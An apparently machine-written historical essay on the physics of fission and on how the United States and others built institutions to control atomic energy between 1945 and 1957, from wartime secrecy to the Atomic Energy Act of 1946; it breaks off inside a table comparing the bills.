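# Nuclear fission and the institutions built for it, 1945 to 1957

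## Fission, the bomb and the idea of a critical juncture

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into lighter ones. It releases millions of times more energy than the chemical reactions in ordinary explosives. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in December 1938, and on 6 August 1945 the United States used it to destroy the Japanese city of Hiroshima. Over the next twelve years, governments decided who would own the plants and materials, who could know how they worked, and whether any international body would have a say over them. On 29 July 1957, the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, entered into force.

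Historians have studied these years closely, and people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to study them too. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) looked for lessons in the period, partly because policymakers treated the atomic bomb as a world-changing technology as soon as they learned of it. They also warn that it is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. Much of what governments argued about depended on a few physical facts.

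### The chain reaction

Every uranium nucleus has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. The two uranium isotopes that matter here are uranium-235 (U-235) and uranium-238 (U-238), each numbered by its total of protons and neutrons. When a neutron hits a U-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits and releases two or three more neutrons. If these go on to split other U-235 nuclei, the result is a chain reaction.

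Suppose that exactly two neutrons from each fission go on to cause another. One fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and after *n* doublings to 2ⁿ. A kilogram of U-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and

$$2^{81} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{24},$$

so about 81 doublings take the reaction from a single nucleus to the whole kilogram. A generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, which puts the full run at a little under one microsecond. That agrees with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects*, a handbook chapter which fits dozens of generations into about a millionth of a second.

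After 40 doublings the reaction has used up less than a billionth of a gram. The last seven generations supply about 99 per cent of the energy. By then the metal is hot enough to fly apart, and as it expands more neutrons escape between the nuclei and the reaction dies. A bomb therefore has to hold together for a few hundredths of a microsecond longer than it otherwise would, and real bombs split only part of their fuel.

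The factor of two is an idealisation, since some neutrons always escape or are absorbed without causing fission. The average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another is called *k*. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, at exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a power reactor, and above 1 it grows. A lump of metal produces neutrons throughout its volume but loses them through its surface. Volume grows faster than surface, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The smallest amount that can keep a reaction going is called the critical mass. It depends on shape, density and purity, and on whether the surroundings reflect neutrons back. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another to make a mass well above critical. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days later, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough for the reaction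 to grow.

### Enriched uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is unsuitable for a bomb because only about one atom in 140 is U-235, and nearly all the rest are U-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A reactor can use natural uranium by surrounding it with a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split U-235.

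Slowing the neutrons does not work for a weapon. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the US government released days after Hiroshima, gives two reasons. Slow neutrons take so many microseconds to act that the explosion would be feeble, and a reactor (then called a "pile") is ordinarily far too big to move. The remaining options are to remove most of the U-238 or to use plutonium.

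Removing U-238 is enrichment, and it is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. What separates them is a difference in mass of little more than one per cent. One wartime method pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the slightly lighter molecules cross slightly faster. In theory a single pass can improve the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by a factor of 1.0043 at best. Going from natural uranium to 90 per cent U-235 means raising that ratio more than 1,200-fold, and since

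$$1.0043^{1660} \approx 1240,$$

the gas must pass through more than 1,600 stages even if every stage is perfect. This is repeated multiplication again, as in the bomb itself, but by 1.0043 each time where the bomb multiplies by nearly two. It also eats ore: a kilogram of U-235 requires at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium, and more in practice, because some U-235 always stays behind. The Americans built their separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

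Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a bomb programme has to make it. When U-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which fissions as readily as U-235. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so ordinary chemistry can separate the two, but the used fuel is so radioactive that the work has to be done by remote control behind thick shielding. The American plutonium reactors and separation plants were at Hanford, in Washington State.

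Enriched uranium and plutonium are the main fissile materials, which can sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Their scarcity limited how fast the wartime project could move. Richard Malenfant, who works with a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first bombs were developed, notes that until early 1945 there was too little enriched material to check key properties of a fast chain reaction by experiment. Trinity, the first test explosion, took place that July.

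### Why control settled on materials

Zaidi and Dafoe recount that by the start of the Second World War, scientists around the world knew that a bomb was possible in theory, and that Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all began programmes. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, was secret, but physicists elsewhere had already read the research published before the war and could repeat the measurements.

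Making fissile material requires more than scientific knowledge. It takes tons of ore, a great deal of electricity or a large reactor, and buildings that are hard to hide from anyone allowed to look for them. A state cannot build a bomb without this material, however good its physicists are. Controlling the material was therefore an obvious way for a government or an international body to control the whole technology, and in 1946 the United States even proposed international ownership of it.

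Engineering knowledge was not as freely available as the physics. Learning how to build a working barrier or shape the explosives took years, and secrecy could at least delay a rival. The plants also have peaceful uses. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can, with more passes, enrich it for a bomb. Control over materials therefore involves extensive control over civilian industry, which is a good part of why governments found it so hard to agree on.

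### Critical junctures and path dependence

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a period when institutions are unusually open to choice. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short compared with the process it sets off, and choices must matter more during it than before or after.

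That process is called path dependence. Once people have settled on one option, going back becomes steadily harder or less likely. The economist Brian Arthur's example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them keep to one side, everybody else has good reason to join them. For Arthur, the outcome depends on chance. Capoccia and Kelemen object that in politics someone with power more often decides it. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's armies spread the French practice across much of Europe.

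The definition has three less obvious consequences. First, a juncture is critical for a particular institution, so the same months can leave several courses open to one body and be uneventful for another. Second, a juncture need not produce change. If leaders seriously considered a different course and could have taken it, the moment was critical even if they then fell back on the old arrangement. Leaving out such near misses biases the study of the cases where change came. Third, a famous decision may not qualify. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law takes effect directly in member states and overrides national law. Capoccia and Kelemen rate these rulings as much less critical than they look, because the court had a standing interest in making them and a steady supply of cases. It might well have made them later if it had not done so then.

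To compare junctures they propose a score:

$$\text{criticalness} = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - \ln P_1} \times \ln\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

Here *P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, *P*₁ its probability afterwards, *T*₀ the length of the juncture, and *T*₁ the time from its end to the outcome. The first factor is high when decisions changed the probability a lot and left the outcome likely. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about seven times as high on it as raising one from 0.9 to 0.95. The ratio *T*₁/*T*₀, called temporal leverage, is how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen's main example is Germany in January 1933, when about a dozen men settled in one month that Hitler would become chancellor. The regime lasted twelve years, which gives a ratio of 144. They intend the formula to make explicit what historians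 already argue about, and do not expect historians to calculate scores, since nobody knows the probabilities.

### Three claims about a new technology

People who say that the bomb forced governments to act may mean that governments had to decide something soon, that the technology determined what they decided, or that the decisions they made then lasted. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

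Driving on the right or the left is a simple example. Once a country has traffic, it soon needs a rule. Nothing about a vehicle favors one side over the other, and either rule would last because everyone would be used to it.

The American record appears to offer strong evidence that the bomb forced an early decision, though some of the speed may have been due to the end of the war. Congress had a bill within two months of Hiroshima, and the president signed a law within a year. But a wartime army project with factories and laboratories would have needed a peacetime owner whatever it made. Zaidi and Dafoe include the aftermath of a catastrophic war and the sight of two ruined cities among their reasons for caution in applying the case to other technologies.

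It is much harder to argue that physics dictated the content of the decision. Physics made some schemes more workable than others, but politicians still had plenty to disagree about. Congress had two rival bills, one friendly to the military and one written for civilian control. Zaidi and Dafoe summarise seven schemes for international control from between July 1944 and June 1946, and these differ on basic points. Not everyone even accepted the case for starting from materials, since the Soviet plan started from a ban on the weapons.

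Whether the decisions lasted is a question about the decades afterwards, and the speed of 1945 and 1946 is no evidence either way.

### Chronology, 1938 to 1957

Most of the dates from October 1945 to August 1949 follow Zaidi and Dafoe's timeline. The U.S. Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946* confirms the dates of the first Atomic Energy Act and of the handover to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that the Act created.

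| Date | Event | Time from Hiroshima |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | 6.6 years before |
| October 1941 | President Roosevelt approves the effort that becomes the Manhattan Project | 3.8 years before |
| 2 December 1942 | First self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago | 2.7 years before |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test in New Mexico | 21 days before |
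| **6 August 1945** | **Hiroshima** | **0** |
| 9 August 1945 | Nagasaki | 3 days |
| 2 September 1945 | Japan signs the surrender | 27 days |
| 3 October 1945 | May-Johnson Bill on domestic control enters Congress | 58 days |
| 15 November 1945 | American, British and Canadian declaration on atomic energy | 101 days |
| 20 December 1945 | Senator McMahon introduces a rival bill | 136 days |
| 27 December 1945 | Moscow communiqué backs a UN commission | 143 days |
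| 24 January 1946 | UN General Assembly creates the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) | 171 days |
| March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | about 7 months |
| 14 June 1946 | United States presents the Baruch Plan | 312 days |
| 19 June 1946 | Soviet Union presents the Gromyko Plan | 317 days |
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | 360 days |
| 30 December 1946 | UNAEC votes 10 to 0 for the American plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain | 511 days |
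| 1 January 1947 | AEC takes over from the army | 513 days |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet test | 4.1 years |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb | 4.5 years |
| 11 January 1952 | General Assembly dissolves the UNAEC | 6.4 years |
| 3 October 1952 | First British test | 7.2 years |
| 1 November 1952 | First American hydrogen device | 7.2 years |
| 8 December 1953 | President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech | 8.3 years |
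| 30 August 1954 | Second Atomic Energy Act | 9.1 years |
| 23 October 1956 | International conference adopts the IAEA Statute | 11.2 years |
| 29 July 1957 | IAEA Statute enters into force | 12.0 years |

The dates give rough estimates of temporal leverage (how long an outcome lasts divided by how long the juncture lasted), but the estimates depend heavily on which outcome one counts. If the juncture is the 360 days from Hiroshima to the first Atomic Energy Act, the ratio for the Act as a whole is about 8, because Congress rewrote it after eight years. The ratio for the AEC, which lasted until 1975, is about 29. Restricted Data, the category of secret atomic information that the Act set up, is still in American law in 2026, so its ratio is over 80.

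Treating all twelve years as one juncture, and measuring by the IAEA's survival to 2026, lowers the figure to about 6. A twelve-year juncture also stretches the concept. Capoccia and Kelemen allow that scholars have used junctures as long as 23 years, but they caution that old constraints are more likely to return, or new ones to appear, over a longer period. Between August 1945 and 1957, the number of nuclear-armed states rose from one to three and the Cold War began.

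## Secrecy and planning before the bomb was public, 1939 to August 1945

Years before Hiroshima, a few scientists and officials were arguing about who should know of the bomb and who should control it. The first was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Nazi Germany in 1933. That year he thought of a neutron chain reaction, though he did not yet know of any process that could sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other.

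*Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the physicists' letters and later interviews, describes how leading British physicists responded coolly to Szilard. They thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and they found secrecy alien to science.

### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

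When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard was living there without a job. He saw that fission might be the process he had been looking for, if each nucleus that split released enough neutrons. He took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered it cautious to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought caution meant assuming that it would work.

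On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group he believed was working on fission. He raised the possibility of bombs, but mainly warned that a cable might follow. Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

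The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi again, and he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Then the French paper reached New York. Fermi said there was no secret left. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was what mattered. He argued that if the Americans kept quiet, they would see Joliot-Curie's results without showing him theirs, and he would have to agree to secrecy.

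Szilard and his friends now had a more detailed scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that was doing related work. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to try.

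On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré in Szilard's circle, cabled the proposal to Paris. Joliot-Curie talked it over at length with his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. According to Weart, they had several reasons to refuse:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- They thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power would come sooner.
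- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting.
- If somebody else published first, they might lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power.
- Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

*Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, finds that it was common knowledge in 1939 that an enormously destructive bomb had come closer. The French had also seen American news reports, one of which wrongly implied that the Washington group had announced the result first. Joliot-Curie cabled that his opinion was "to publish now", and the plan to withhold publication collapsed.

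The next French paper, published on 22 April, put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough to make a chain reaction plausible. Weart credits this paper with prompting scientists to approach the British and German governments, and perhaps the Soviet one.

### From voluntary restraint to censorship

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. That October a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein prompted President Roosevelt to set up a small uranium committee, which Szilard hoped would take charge of secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

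Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design. George Pegram, the senior physicist whose ruling had ended the 1939 scheme at Columbia, asked Fermi to keep secret a new measurement showing that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to make a good moderator. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft paper predicting the process by which reactors make plutonium, an element nobody had yet discovered. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

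In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step of Turner's process, though its authors had not seen the connection. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just obtained a place on a National Research Council committee on publications, used his position to propose a plan to journal editors. They would send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee would circulate the papers by mail and decide which to hold back. The papers' original dates would be recorded so that their authors kept the credit. Within weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, without any government involvement. France was falling to the German army at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure only six months earlier. When Berkeley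 scientists discovered plutonium that December, they sent their findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war (Inference, 2021).

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told the researcher Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that civilian government agencies took over the physicists' secrecy system, and that the army had taken over from those agencies by 1943. The people who set up the early controls thought the controls would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war.

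### How much the secrecy achieved

Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and cautions that nobody had independently checked them. She thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events could have gone. The delay may not have mattered much, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She also thinks Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes.

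French silence probably would not have prevented this for long. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that, after hearing of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of each other.

Secrecy about the carbon measurement is more likely to have mattered. German scientists got the figure wrong, gave up on carbon, and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Ord agrees that Fermi's silence probably forced them into this, but adds that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite, a form of carbon, in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. Turner's silence about plutonium did not keep the idea from Germany, where physicists had worked it out by July 1940. It may have done more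 to delay the Soviet Union, which learned of plutonium through spies in 1943. But the secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known names had vanished from American journals and guessed why. Ord credits the atomic scientists with some notable successes, but does not think they obviously did good on balance.

### Bohr's approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt

Planning for the peace started later than secrecy. In October 1941 Roosevelt discussed "after-war control" with Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, but the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* finds no follow-up. Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for a small group of senior officials, and Bush, by Ord's account, told the scientists not to discuss it. In June 1942 Bush and the chemist James Conant sent Roosevelt the plan for a full bomb programme. According to Wellerstein's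 blog, Restricted Data, the plan contained great detail about the plants but very little about what the weapon was for.

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark and joined the British-American project, and by early 1944 he was thinking mainly about what would follow it. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he had close friends among Soviet physicists and was sure that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. He therefore expected an arms race, and he thought that effective control would require a much more open world. In a 1950 letter to the United Nations, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled urging that the wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, consult on their future security while they still had reason to trust each other.

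Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944 for half an hour, half the time he had been promised. According to the newsletter writer johnw, Bohr's son Aage, who came with him, remembered Churchill lecturing them "like schoolboys". Roosevelt was friendlier. He had received a memorandum from Bohr through the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, and on 26 August he talked with Bohr for an hour and a half. Aage thought the president liked Bohr's ideas.

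Less than four weeks later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a secret note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for atomic work.) They rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt had already heard Bohr out when he initialled the refusal, so he was more responsible for it than in Ord's version, where Bohr persuaded Roosevelt and Churchill then blocked the plan.

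### The Bush-Conant memorandum

Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park note to any of his advisers. Bush learned its gist on 22 September, when Roosevelt told him at the White House that he wanted complete exchange with Britain on atomic matters after the war. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he thought too close a partnership with Britain might damage relations with Russia, but could not say so because Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell was in the room. The memo also records Bush's impression that Bohr wanted to reveal the bomb at once, threaten Germany with it, and let Britain and America control it and keep the peace, though the last part is almost the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

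The next day, in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he and Conant were not the president's normal advisers on foreign policy, and that those who were should insist on being heard. Two days later he went to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. In a second letter to Conant, also on Atomic Archive, Bush reported telling Stimson that Roosevelt "had thought the matter only part way through". Stimson agreed that the subject needed proper study, but doubted he could hold the president's attention for long enough. By Bush's account, Stimson had neither the strength nor the time to work out a policy himself and "grasped at" Bush's offer to draft something with Conant.

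In a memorandum finished at the end of September 1944, Bush and Conant forecast that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, and argued that secrecy would lead to a dangerous competition. They proposed the free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. The first Soviet test came four years and eleven months later, so their forecast was early by a year or two. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was still estimating in the spring of 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years.

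Stimson received the memorandum, but neither he nor Bush ever sent it to Roosevelt. Restricted Data (2012) describes how the memorandum's authors worked openly that autumn on the international control of biological weapons, with the hidden aim of testing rules that might later suit the bomb.

### Stimson's memorandum and the Interim Committee

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and his successor, Harry Truman, knew almost nothing about the project. On 25 April Stimson brought him a short memorandum. Stimson warned in it that within four months the United States would probably have a bomb that could destroy a city, and that it could not expect to remain the only country with one. He wrote that control would require rights of inspection nobody had contemplated. He also asked for a committee to advise on policy, and Truman agreed after reading the memorandum.

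Groves had prepared a report for the same meeting. Two days earlier, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) had taken a more hopeful view. He wrote that if America kept its lead in atomic weapons, it would be much safer and the chances of world peace would greatly increase.

The Interim Committee first met on 9 May. Stimson chaired it, and Bush and Conant were among its members. Stimson called the bomb "a revolutionary change in the relations of man to the universe", but was unsure what to do about it. Bush and Conant still favoured free exchange under an international organisation. James Byrnes, Truman's representative and soon to be secretary of state, wanted to build as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union more manageable.

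The committee leaned towards Byrnes's view and tentatively concluded that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow. On 6 June Stimson gave Truman an outline in which every country would make its atomic work public and an international committee would have full power to inspect. The United States would disclose no secrets until that system was in place, and would stockpile fissile material if the Soviet Union refused. The committee also had lawyers draft a bill for domestic control.

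On 21 June, at the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, the committee recommended telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and perhaps offering later talks. British and American officials prepared an answer in case Stalin asked for details. According to the minutes kept by Bundy and Makins, Truman might say that he was not ready to go further at present. At the Potsdam Conference on 24 July, Truman casually mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not propose talks. Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the bomb, did not ask for details and said he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan.

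### The Franck Report

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had designed the first reactors, argued that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely. The committee, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. If there was no demonstration, the committee wanted the government to keep the bomb secret for as long as possible and use the extra years to build up its lead.

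Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific panel (Fermi, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton) said it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee confirmed its earlier advice to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The debate over a demonstration left the Franck report's case for international control largely unanswered.

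### Why the government had settled so little

One explanation is that the officials responsible were too busy with the war. Stimson's admission in September 1944 supports this, as does the contrast with Chicago, where the scientists had more time but no say in policy. CERN Courier notes that the laboratory there had largely solved its main problems, and that its scientists began to discuss the postwar uses of nuclear energy as the pace of work slackened.

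Secrecy explains more of what went wrong in 1944 than lack of time does. More free time would not have let Bush see the Hyde Park note by Roosevelt and Churchill or corrected his idea of what Bohr wanted. The problem lasted into the next presidency. According to a footnote in the State Department's edition of the note, American officials had no authenticated text after Roosevelt's death, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. Secrecy also made the shortage of time worse, because the few people who knew about the bomb could not hand the question to a larger staff.

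Neither explanation fits the Interim Committee as well. Its members knew about the bomb and had a mandate to plan for it, but they produced only a tentative formula because Byrnes and Bush wanted different things. The lack of an international plan was also partly deliberate, since Roosevelt and Churchill had considered the idea at Hyde Park and rejected it. By 6 August 1945 the American government had press statements, a technical history and a draft domestic bill, but no agreed position on international control.

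## How the United States chose civilian control, August 1945 to August 1946

Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, two War Department lawyers, had drafted a domestic atomic energy bill by the time the bomb fell on Hiroshima. They started from a proposal that Bush and Conant had sent to Stimson in 1944, and modelled the organisation on the Manhattan Project. A commission of nine part-time members would set policy, and a full-time administrator and his deputy would run the plants and laboratories. The commission could acquire property, do research, regulate every form of nuclear energy and write its own security rules.

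When the Interim Committee (1945) reviewed the draft on 19 July, it disagreed about who should sit on the commission. The lawyers had reserved four of the nine seats for officers, two from the army and two from the navy. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall replied that the subject was mainly military, and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Groves suggested appointing members with military experience who did not represent the services. Bush also thought the censorship clauses too broad, and Conant disliked the commission's sweeping powers over university research. The two men had privately raised many of the objections that other scientists would soon make to the bill in public.

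### The May-Johnson bill and the scientists' revolt

On 3 October Truman sent Congress a message on atomic energy. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado sponsored an atomic energy bill, which, according to EBSCO, went to the military affairs committees of both houses. Accounts differ on how carefully the administration had examined it first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* states that the federal agencies concerned had approved the bill, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* states that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had approved it before it reached Congress.

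May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, held a hearing on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. Scientists protested at the haste, and May agreed to a second day, 18 October. The printed record of both days, *Atomic energy, hearings, 79th Congress, 1st session, on H. R. 4280* (1945), runs to 141 pages. The committee then endorsed an amended bill over a minority's objections, but the full House never voted on it.

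The critics had three main complaints:

- The administrator and deputy could be serving officers, and would probably dominate commissioners who came in part-time. A clause requiring the administrator to keep his deputy informed made people suspect that the War Department had an army man and a navy man in mind.
- Anyone who broke the security rules faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.
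- The commission would have great power over research. Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor whom the Atomic Scientists of Chicago had recruited, argued, as the Nuclear Museum recounts, that the government could not support a bill that amounted to a judgement on how research is best done.

*Time* reported that scientists thought the bill reflected the army's view of the atom as primarily a weapon. Those at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and at Oak Ridge were especially hostile. They had tolerated military control of research during the war but did not intend to accept it afterwards. Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey, who had won the Nobel Prize for discovering heavy hydrogen, were prominent among them. That autumn the local groups joined in a Federation of Atomic Scientists and began to lobby in Washington, which physicists had rarely done before.

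Scientists were divided over the bill. Lawrence and Fermi found it acceptable, as did Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. All three had served on the Interim Committee's scientific panel and knew the men who had commissioned the draft. The younger scientists at the laboratories knew the army mainly as the organisation that had censored their mail and told them whom they could talk to.

### McMahon's committee and his bill

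In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held up the May-Johnson bill. He wanted a special joint committee of both houses on atomic energy, but did not get one. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to set up its own special committee, which he chaired. This took atomic energy away from the Senate's military affairs committee, where Johnson's bill had gone.

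McMahon's committee held hearings until 20 December, and the testimony covered much more than the drafting of a law. Groves told the senators that he wanted to keep making bombs, at about $500 million a year, until a workable international policy existed. Time's *The Atomic Age* reports that he also called for inspectors who could go "into every man's house" anywhere in the world. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had visited the damaged cities of Japan that September, told the committee that there was more to learn from what he saw there than the newspapers had yet reported, according to the hearing transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Atomic Energy*.

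As support for the May-Johnson bill weakened, Truman withdrew his own. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute. James Newman and Byron Miller, government lawyers who had disliked the War Department's version from the start, were its main drafters. The substitute provided for five full-time commissioners and did not exempt serving officers from the existing rules against their holding civilian office. Scientists broadly supported it because it began with liberal provisions on research and publication.

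Truman set out his own terms in a letter to McMahon dated 1 February (Truman Library, 1946). He wanted a commission "composed exclusively of civilians", though retired officers could serve on it. He preferred three members and called it essential that they work full-time for the government. He wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissile material, with no private patents in that field. Under his terms, private firms could develop devices that used atomic energy, but anyone who patented such a device would have to license the patent to others for a reasonable fee.

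Truman probably had another reason for changing sides besides his dislike of military rule. Royall and Marbury had wanted commissioners with indefinite terms whom the president could remove only on limited grounds, and the Interim Committee had favoured paying them by the day to protect them from political pressure. Having just ordered the use of two atomic bombs, Truman had reason to be wary of handing the whole programme to nine part-time experts whom he could not easily dismiss.

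Groves disliked nearly everything about the new bill. According to Atomic Archive, he thought it had weak security provisions and too few military men, and he objected to putting the weapons in civilian custody. He also thought more eminent people would agree to serve if the work was part-time.

### The spy scandal and the Vandenberg amendment

On 16 February 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring in Canada. McMahon called a closed session with Byrnes, Groves and J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project.

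The government already knew all this. Gouzenko had defected in September, and the Canadian prime minister had told Truman about it before the May-Johnson bill reached Congress. Most of the senators, however, were learning of it for the first time. The committee rewrote the section on information in its own bill, changing the title from "Dissemination" to "Control", and the members who wanted a larger role for the armed forces were now in a stronger position.

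Vandenberg proposed a committee of army and navy representatives to work alongside the commission. His first version let the committee take up anything it thought relevant to national defence and security, which might have covered all of the commission's work. McMahon and the scientists objected strongly, and Vandenberg narrowed the committee's remit to military applications.

The resulting Military Liaison Committee could object to the commission's decisions but not veto them. The commission had to consult it on every matter that the officers thought related to military applications, including making and storing bombs. If the officers thought the commission was interfering with the services' responsibilities, they could go to the secretaries of war and the navy. If either of these civilian secretaries agreed with them, he could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

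The Senate passed the bill on 1 June by a voice vote, without dissent. In the House it went to the committee chaired by May, whose own bill it had displaced. The committee heard witnesses again from 11 to 26 June. The House passed an amended version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. Members of both houses then met to reconcile the texts and removed most of the important House amendments.

Patents were one of the disputed points. Senator Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, spoke for 90 minutes in favour of the Senate's strict patent provisions. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, suggests that he had a business motive. Miller, whose account the post quotes, writes instead that Millikin had studied the House's objections and concluded that only the Senate text would both protect secrecy and serve the public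 in a field that taxpayers had paid for. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

### The two bills and the Act

Some of the May-Johnson terms below come from Royall and Marbury's draft of July 1945, and the patent terms for the McMahon bill come from Truman's letter. The last column follows the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946).

| Subject | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Final Act, August 1946 |
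| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five, full-time | Five, full-time, with a general manager whom the president appoints |
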